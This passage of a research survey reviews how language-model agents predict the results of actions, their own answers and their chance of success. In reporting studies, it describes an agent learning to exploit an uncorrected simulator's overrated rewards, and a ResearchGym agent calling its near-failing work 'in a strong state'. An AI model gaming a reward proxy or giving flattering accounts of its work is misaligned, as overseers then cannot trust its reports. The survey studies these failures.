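*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) makes the prediction part of the agent's output. In the main task, the agent designs molecules with five desirable properties, such as being easy to make, acting weakly on one protein and acting strongly on another. For each molecule, the agent must write down the values it expects before it calls an evaluator, which returns the actual values. The reward is a weighted average of the molecule's score and the prediction's accuracy, so a wrong prediction lowers the reward even if the molecule is good.

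Each version could evaluate 3,000 molecules, and the table gives the average score of the best one over five runs.

| Version | Best score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one proposal at a time | 4.088 |
| The same, with predictions | 4.150 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools and several rounds of revision | 4.071 |
| The same, with predictions | 4.329 |
| The same, with predictions and training on past results | 4.346 |
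| Full method, with predictions and reinforcement learning | 4.385 |
| Qwen3-32B, one proposal at a time | 4.172 |

Most of the gain came from having the agent make predictions, before any further training. Reinforcement learning, in which wrong predictions reduced the reward, added 0.056, less than the variation between runs. Training on past results reduced prediction errors but raised the score by only 0.017, so better predictions didn't lead to much better molecules. For an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding predictions to single proposals lowered the score slightly.

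The molecule results also don't show planning in the sense of evaluating actions without taking them. The required format has the agent write the molecule, then the prediction, and then immediately call the evaluator, so a prediction can't stop the agent from testing that molecule. It can only help the agent choose the next one, once the agent has seen how wrong the prediction was. Li, Ran and colleagues also report that prediction error fell during the search. This could be because the agent modeled the evaluator better, or because it proposed molecules increasingly similar to those it had already tested.

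WMLLM comes closer than the other systems to predicting the effects of the model's own actions, because the agent predicts the result of its action and real outcomes correct it. But the result is a list of measurements on a molecule, much simpler than the state of an environment. In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, where actions do change the environment, the method raised the success rate from 30.0% to 43.6%.

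### Looking things up before predicting

When an agent working in a company's files changes a customer's order, the result may depend on an exception to the policy that covers the account listed in the customer's record. A simulator that models the software exactly could still predict the wrong result if it hasn't been given that exception.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can make up to six read-only queries of the real data before it predicts the reply to a hypothetical action. It can also run Python to compute the exact text of the reply. The agent simulates up to 16 complete plans this way, picks the most promising and carries out only that one.

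They show that a program can read much less if it chooses each query based on the result of the last one. If the relevant fact is three lookups away and each lookup could point to any of ten items, four reads are enough. If that fact is ten bits long, a program that has to choose in advance everything it will read may need to read about 800 of the 1,000 possible items to be right 90% of the time.

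The table compares three simulators for the same agent, Qwen3.5-35B, choosing among 16 plans. The first predicts from a single prompt. The second is Qwen-AgentWorld, the same model after the Qwen Team trained it to predict how software responds. The third is the simulator that looks things up, with no added training. The figures are the percentage of tasks on which the chosen plan succeeded in the real environment.

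| Tasks | Single prompt | Trained simulator | Simulator that looks things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 52.0 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| Retail customer service | 14.0 | 62.3 | 79.8 |
| Everyday apps, hardest level | 6.2 | 13.2 | 33.3 |
| Office work across three programs | 7.1 | 33.0 | 42.0 |

Across all settings tested, the lookups beat the single prompt by 40 points on average and the trained simulator by 12. The gains were also large for newer models. With a single simulated plan, GPT-5.4 went from 21% to 82% on the easiest everyday-app tasks. These results agree with GlobeBench, where models differed mainly in how well they tracked the state. When the simulator could read the current state, a general-purpose model usually predicted the result well enough to choose a plan.

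Real data improves each prediction here, but real outcomes don't correct the model. The simulator also reads the state as it was before the plan began, so if the third step depends on a file that the first step would have changed, the simulator has to infer the new contents from its own earlier predictions.

### Errors that grow and errors that agents exploit

Errors accumulate when a simulator has to continue from its own predictions. If errors are independent, the simulator that Gao and colleagues trained would correctly predict 20 routine steps in a row about 94% of the time, but three steps in a row that reveal new objects less than 2% of the time. The systems that work best avoid this accumulation. WebDreamer and WM-PPO predict one step and use a score instead of predicting later steps, and the simulator of Li, Inan and colleagues goes back to the real data at every step.

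A different failure appears when an agent trains against a simulator that nobody corrects. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained an agent to propose changes to how small language models are trained. Testing a proposal means training a model, and they estimated that testing every proposal the agent made during its training would take more than a million GPU-hours. So they gave GPT-6 Sol 100 real results in its prompt, had it predict how much each proposal would help, and used the predictions as rewards.

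Given two proposals for the same situation, the simulator at first picked the better one 72% of the time. After 128 training steps it did so only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-6 Sol, the simulator, hadn't changed, but the agent had learned to make the kind of proposal that the simulator overrated. In one case the simulator predicted a reward between 0.7 and 1.25 for a change to an optimizer, and the real value was −1.46. That change grew from 30% to 79% of the agent's proposals for NanoChat, the model family it applied to.

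Lin and colleagues fixed most of this by stopping four times during the 128 steps to run the proposals that the simulator rated highest and add the real results to its prompt. Accuracy then stayed at 61% or above, and the bad proposal's share fell to 8%. Sutton's maze programs could correct an overoptimistic model because they acted on its predictions and saw them fail. An agent that trains only on predictions can't do this without test runs. The test runs don't correct the opposite error, because a good proposal that the simulator underrates never gets one. Sutton's programs missed the shortcut for the same reason.

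An agent can also predict outcomes accurately and still choose badly. In the ALFWorld experiment, the critic was given the real results of two actions but ranked them correctly only 57% of the time, because most of the differences were small. In the quarter of pairs where its two estimates differed most, it was right 71% of the time. How much a prediction of the next state helps depends on how well the agent judges which states are good, which is why Sutton lists the value function separately from the transition model. An agent can also fail to act on a correct prediction, as the model that Okcu and colleagues tested in a grid sometimes did.

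### What pretraining supplies and what the added training supplies

The survey *World Models* asks whether language models learn enough in pretraining to plan reliably or still need to learn the dynamics explicitly. The table lists the source of each system's predictions.

| System | Starting model | Added training on transitions | Correction by real outcomes | Where the prediction happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
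| Hao and colleagues | LLaMA-33B, pretrained only | None | None | Separate prompt to the same model |
| Gu and colleagues, with GPT-4o | GPT-4o | None | None, but each step starts from the real page | Separate prompt |
| Gu and colleagues, with Dreamer-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.1 million web actions | Only during that training | Separate model |
| *CWM* | 32-billion-parameter model | Python and Docker records | Only during training | Same network that writes the code |
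| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | The agent's own transitions | Throughout training | Separate simulator, absent from the finished agent |
| Li, Ran and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Reward for accurate predictions | In the prompt and through the reward | Part of the agent's output |
| Li, Inan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-35B | None | None, but the simulator reads real data | Separate call to the same model |
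| Lin and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol | None | Real results added to the prompt | Separate, frozen model |

The results without added training support the view that pretraining supplies a usable transition model. LLaMA-33B used look-ahead to solve block puzzles that it couldn't solve without it, GPT-4o improved web agents on all three benchmarks, and general-purpose models that could look things up beat a model trained for the job. Other results support the view that the added training matters more. Qwen2-VL-7B was of little use as a web simulator until it was trained on millions of transitions, and the frozen world model stopped helping as the policy changed.

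The first argument is limited because "no added training" means that the experimenters added none. Apart from LLaMA-33B, every model in those rows had already been through instruction training and often reinforcement learning, and its developers may have trained it on records of agents acting in software. The evidence for pretraining alone therefore comes only from LLaMA-33B and some puzzles with simple rules. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same model as a simulator in the same planner after each stage of its training, starting with the version that has only been pretrained.

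General training and training on transitions each give language models part of their ability to predict the consequences of actions. General-purpose models can already predict the usual result of a common action well enough to rank a few options one step ahead. Training on transitions teaches them how a particular environment responds, and it matters most for small models. The ALFWorld experiment, in which each kind of training contributed about a third of the available gain, is the best measurement of how much each one adds, but it covers only one small model in one simple game.

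In most of these systems, the language model predicts the consequences of actions, and a hand-written program does the planning by deciding when to ask for a prediction, which actions to ask about and how to compare the answers. An agent built this way can have every part of Sutton's scheme, but its success doesn't show that the language model would predict the consequences of an action without being prompted. The success of the agent that Gao and colleagues trained doesn't show this either, because that agent runs without the world model it learned from.

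## Predicting the results of the model's own outputs

A model that predicts well when a planning program prompts it may still not foresee what follows its own next message or command.

Suppose a customer-service model is about to refuse a refund. It needs only a policy to predict the refusal, because the refusal is its own output. To predict a consequence of the refusal, such as the customer demanding a manager, it needs a transition model.

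### Which tokens later training scores

Pretraining computes a loss on every token, so a transcript trains the model to predict both speakers. In later training, such as fine-tuning on recordings of an agent at work, developers usually compute the loss only on the tokens the agent wrote. They mask replies from users and tools, leaving them out of the loss but keeping them in the context, where they still affect later predictions.

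Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, describe masking as the standard for fine-tuning agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises never training on tokens the model didn't write. *ReToolSQL* (2026) follows the same rule for a model learning to query databases, partly to keep it from memorizing the rows its queries return. There is less evidence about chat models because companies rarely publish these details. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, computed the loss only on the assistant's turns when they fine-tuned a small chat model.

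Masking tool output makes sense in reinforcement learning, where the update makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Without the mask, the update after a failed attempt would lower the probability of the error message the tool had just returned. An ordinary prediction loss instead raises the probability of whatever the tool returned, so it trains P(o | h, a), as in pretraining. *What Broke & Why* recommends the mask in both cases because the model doesn't control the tool's text, but a transition model is supposed to predict things the agent doesn't control.

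Zhang and colleagues tested how masking terminal output during fine-tuning affects a model's ability to predict that output. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal sessions recorded from another model, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version to predict only the agent's tokens and another, ActObs, to predict the terminal output as well. They then compared how well each version and the original model predicted the output in 300 new sessions. The masked version did worse than the original model on most of the output. ActObs did better than the original, even on error lines and other text that varies from one command to the next.

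Masking therefore did more than leave the ability untrained. At the start of fine-tuning, the weight changes that helped the model predict actions mostly helped it predict output too. The cosine similarity between the two gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.83. It fell to about zero within 20 of the 781 training steps, and from then on learning to predict actions no longer helped the model predict output.

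The effect on the agents' success was smaller and less consistent. After the same reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter ActObs model solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6% for the masked version. The 8-billion-parameter ActObs model did slightly worse than the masked version on a single attempt (11.0% versus 12.3%) but was more likely to solve a task at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% versus 23.6%).

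ActObs learns from the results of another model's commands. ECHO, PaW and TAPO instead score outcomes during reinforcement learning, when the actions are the model's own, and RWML rewards the model when its predicted state agrees with the real one. Zhang and colleagues also tried ECHO. On the masked 8-billion-parameter model, replacing ordinary reinforcement learning with ECHO lowered single-attempt success from 12.3% to 9.6% but raised success within 16 attempts from 23.6% to 25.8%.

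### The user's reply

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether models can predict a reply to their own answers. They had 11 open models answer questions in math, science and following instructions, then had each model write the user's next turn. A separate language model judged whether each simulated reply reacted to the conversation, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human judgments.

When the models always took their most probable token, genuine replies were rare. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the largest, accuracy on grade-school math rose from 42% to 97%, but the rate of genuine replies never exceeded 1%. The Qwen models usually repeated the original question. The gpt-oss models tended to copy the answer they had just given, and GLM-4.7 often kept planning as if it were still the assistant. Some models gave genuine replies more often when sampled more randomly. Qwen3.5-27B's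 rate on math rose from 0% to 22%, but gpt-oss-120b's stayed at 0.1%.

These numbers don't show that the models would mispredict real people. A person who gets a correct answer to an arithmetic problem often says nothing more. The judge also scored whether a reply was grounded in the conversation, not whether it matched what a user went on to say. The test measures what a model writes by default, though, as Patel pointed out to Sutton, you can also ask a model what the user might say.

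The more useful experiments changed the model's message to see whether the simulated user's reply changed with it. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off roughly the last quarter of each math answer, the share of genuine replies rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for gpt-oss-120b. In one case, GLM-4.7's simulated user told the assistant to complete its answer. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the end of a poem, the simulated user liked the poem but complained that it was shorter than the 350 words requested. So the replies these models predict depend on their own messages. Cutting off the math answers did not improve Qwen3.5-27B's simulated replies.

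Masking can't fully explain the low rates. Shekkizhar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of collaborative conversation, scoring only the assistant's turns. Genuine replies rose from 1–2% to 46–48% on two of the benchmarks, although the model's math accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. Learning to collaborate better apparently taught the model something about the other side of the conversation. A version trained with reinforcement learning kept its math accuracy, and its rate of genuine replies reached 9–10%.

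### Whether an attempt will succeed

An agent might also predict whether it will complete a task. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its predicted probability of success estimates the value of the starting state under its own policy. This number depends on the agent's own actions, but it doesn't give the result of any particular step.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after reading the finished code. The table gives the average estimates in percent. The last two columns give the probability that a task the agent solved received a higher estimate than one it failed, where guessing would give 0.5.

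| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate on reading the finished code | Ranking before starting | Ranking on reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 47 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 67 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 17 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely separated the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Their confidence fell during the work, but about as much on the tasks they solved as on those they failed, so the fall doesn't seem to be a sensible reaction to difficulty. Claude's estimates fell 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 on those it failed. Asking the copy of the model that reviewed the work to look for bugs cut the overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex,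 this lowered every estimate by about the same amount and didn't better separate successes from failures.

Models were also overconfident in other tests, but they were better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks without being able to reason through them first. All were overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on terminal tasks by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the result, was 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than any of the small models.

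### The model's own answers

Predicting success is hard partly because it depends on a long series of the model's own choices. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler case, in which a model predicts a property of its own short answer. For example, they asked models what the second character of their response would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u".

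Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior no better than guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of prompts. To test whether a model has information about itself that an observer lacks, they also trained a second model on the first one's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

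Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, without asking it anything about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property they asked for. That would explain why it failed to predict the sentiment of a movie review it would write, since a review is too long to simulate in one pass. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

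Later researchers disagreed about what the advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that it could come from differences between the two models, such as their training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that models predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that the model may have access others lack, but says that simulating an answer doesn't require monitoring one's own internal states. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage when two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to predict how their answers would change. Each model predicted the other's changes as well as its own.

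*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest test. It measured nine kinds of behavior in 12 model set-ups from six companies, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure in each of many subjects, and compared several ways of predicting those rates. The table gives the average correlation with the measured behavior, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

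| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
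| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent, by 15 points on average. The frontier models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were better at predicting how AI systems behave but no better at identifying their own tendencies.

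These results don't contradict Binder's, because a model might be able to simulate a one-word answer but not a long exchange. The failure also matters for predicting consequences, because to predict the state several steps ahead, an agent must predict both what it will do at each step and how that will change the state.

### Words chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may choose a later word before reaching it. Rhyming verse is a convenient test, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the earlier words have to lead to it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyme words before it starts the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of similar planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

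That study required evidence that the activations represented the final word early and that this representation influenced the words in between. The same thing happens in question answering, where a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. Choosing the right article therefore depends on a noun it hasn't written yet.

Choosing a rhyme word in advance is planning in the everyday sense, but the planned word is one of the model's own future actions. Its appearance doesn't depend on anything outside the model, and the only transition is the trivial addition of a token to the text. Predicting that a reader will laugh at the rhyme would require a model of the reader, which the rhyme experiments didn't test for.

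### Surprise and adjustment

Sutton told Patel that a language model isn't surprised by what happens. In the weakest sense, surprise means assigning a low probability to an event, and models do that. A network can assign a probability to any text it reads, including a user's reply. If it gave the reply a probability of 0.001, the loss would be 6.9, about ten times the loss for a reply with a probability of 0.5. In ordinary use, however, this loss has no effect.

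A stronger form is a change of behavior later in the same conversation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Agents often recover from results they didn't want. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained kept changing a virtual machine's launch settings until it found a memory configuration that worked. Results in the context can also improve predictions. Lin and colleagues added real results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt, which kept it from overrating bad proposals.

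But agents can also explain away a failed prediction. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research projects, one agent predicted that its program's scores "should improve substantially", but they stayed near zero. It later described its work as in a strong state, when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. Agents tended to blame poor results on the settings or the length of training instead of questioning their approach.

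In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to something they weren't looking for. They put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, usually in a file called "solution". On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, gpt-oss-120b read a help page listing a command that displays the full solution. It read the page in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5% of runs.

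The agents' reasoning mostly didn't mention the solution, which suggests that they weren't avoiding it because they suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning, and it found no case of an agent avoiding the solution out of suspicion. When the researchers put the solution in the prompt, the agents used it far more often. More reasoning also helped on Terminal-Bench, where the share of agents that used a solution they had seen rose from 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest. Three attempts to fine-tune agents to use solutions they had seen failed.

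The researchers suspect that the cause is the training records. In recordings of expert agents, the tool's output almost always fits the expert's plan, so a model that imitates them learns to look for what it expects. The experiment tests surprise less directly than the research projects do, since the agents hadn't predicted that there would be no solution. It also used models that newer ones have surpassed.

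Sutton asks for a lasting change to the weights. In the interview with Patel, he defined knowledge as being about what will happen if you take some action, or which events follow others. Because such knowledge is about the agent's stream of experience, the agent can test it against that stream and learn continually. Corrections held only in the context don't accumulate this way. An agent that finds out that a command deletes its log files may make the same mistake in its next session unless someone saves a note.

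Training a language model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior, because the same weights produce both the prediction and the action. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models on records of their own behavior improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behavior, so a trained model's self-predictions partly described its behavior before training. Dyna avoids this problem because it keeps its model of the environment in a separate table, where recording what a move did doesn't alter the move.
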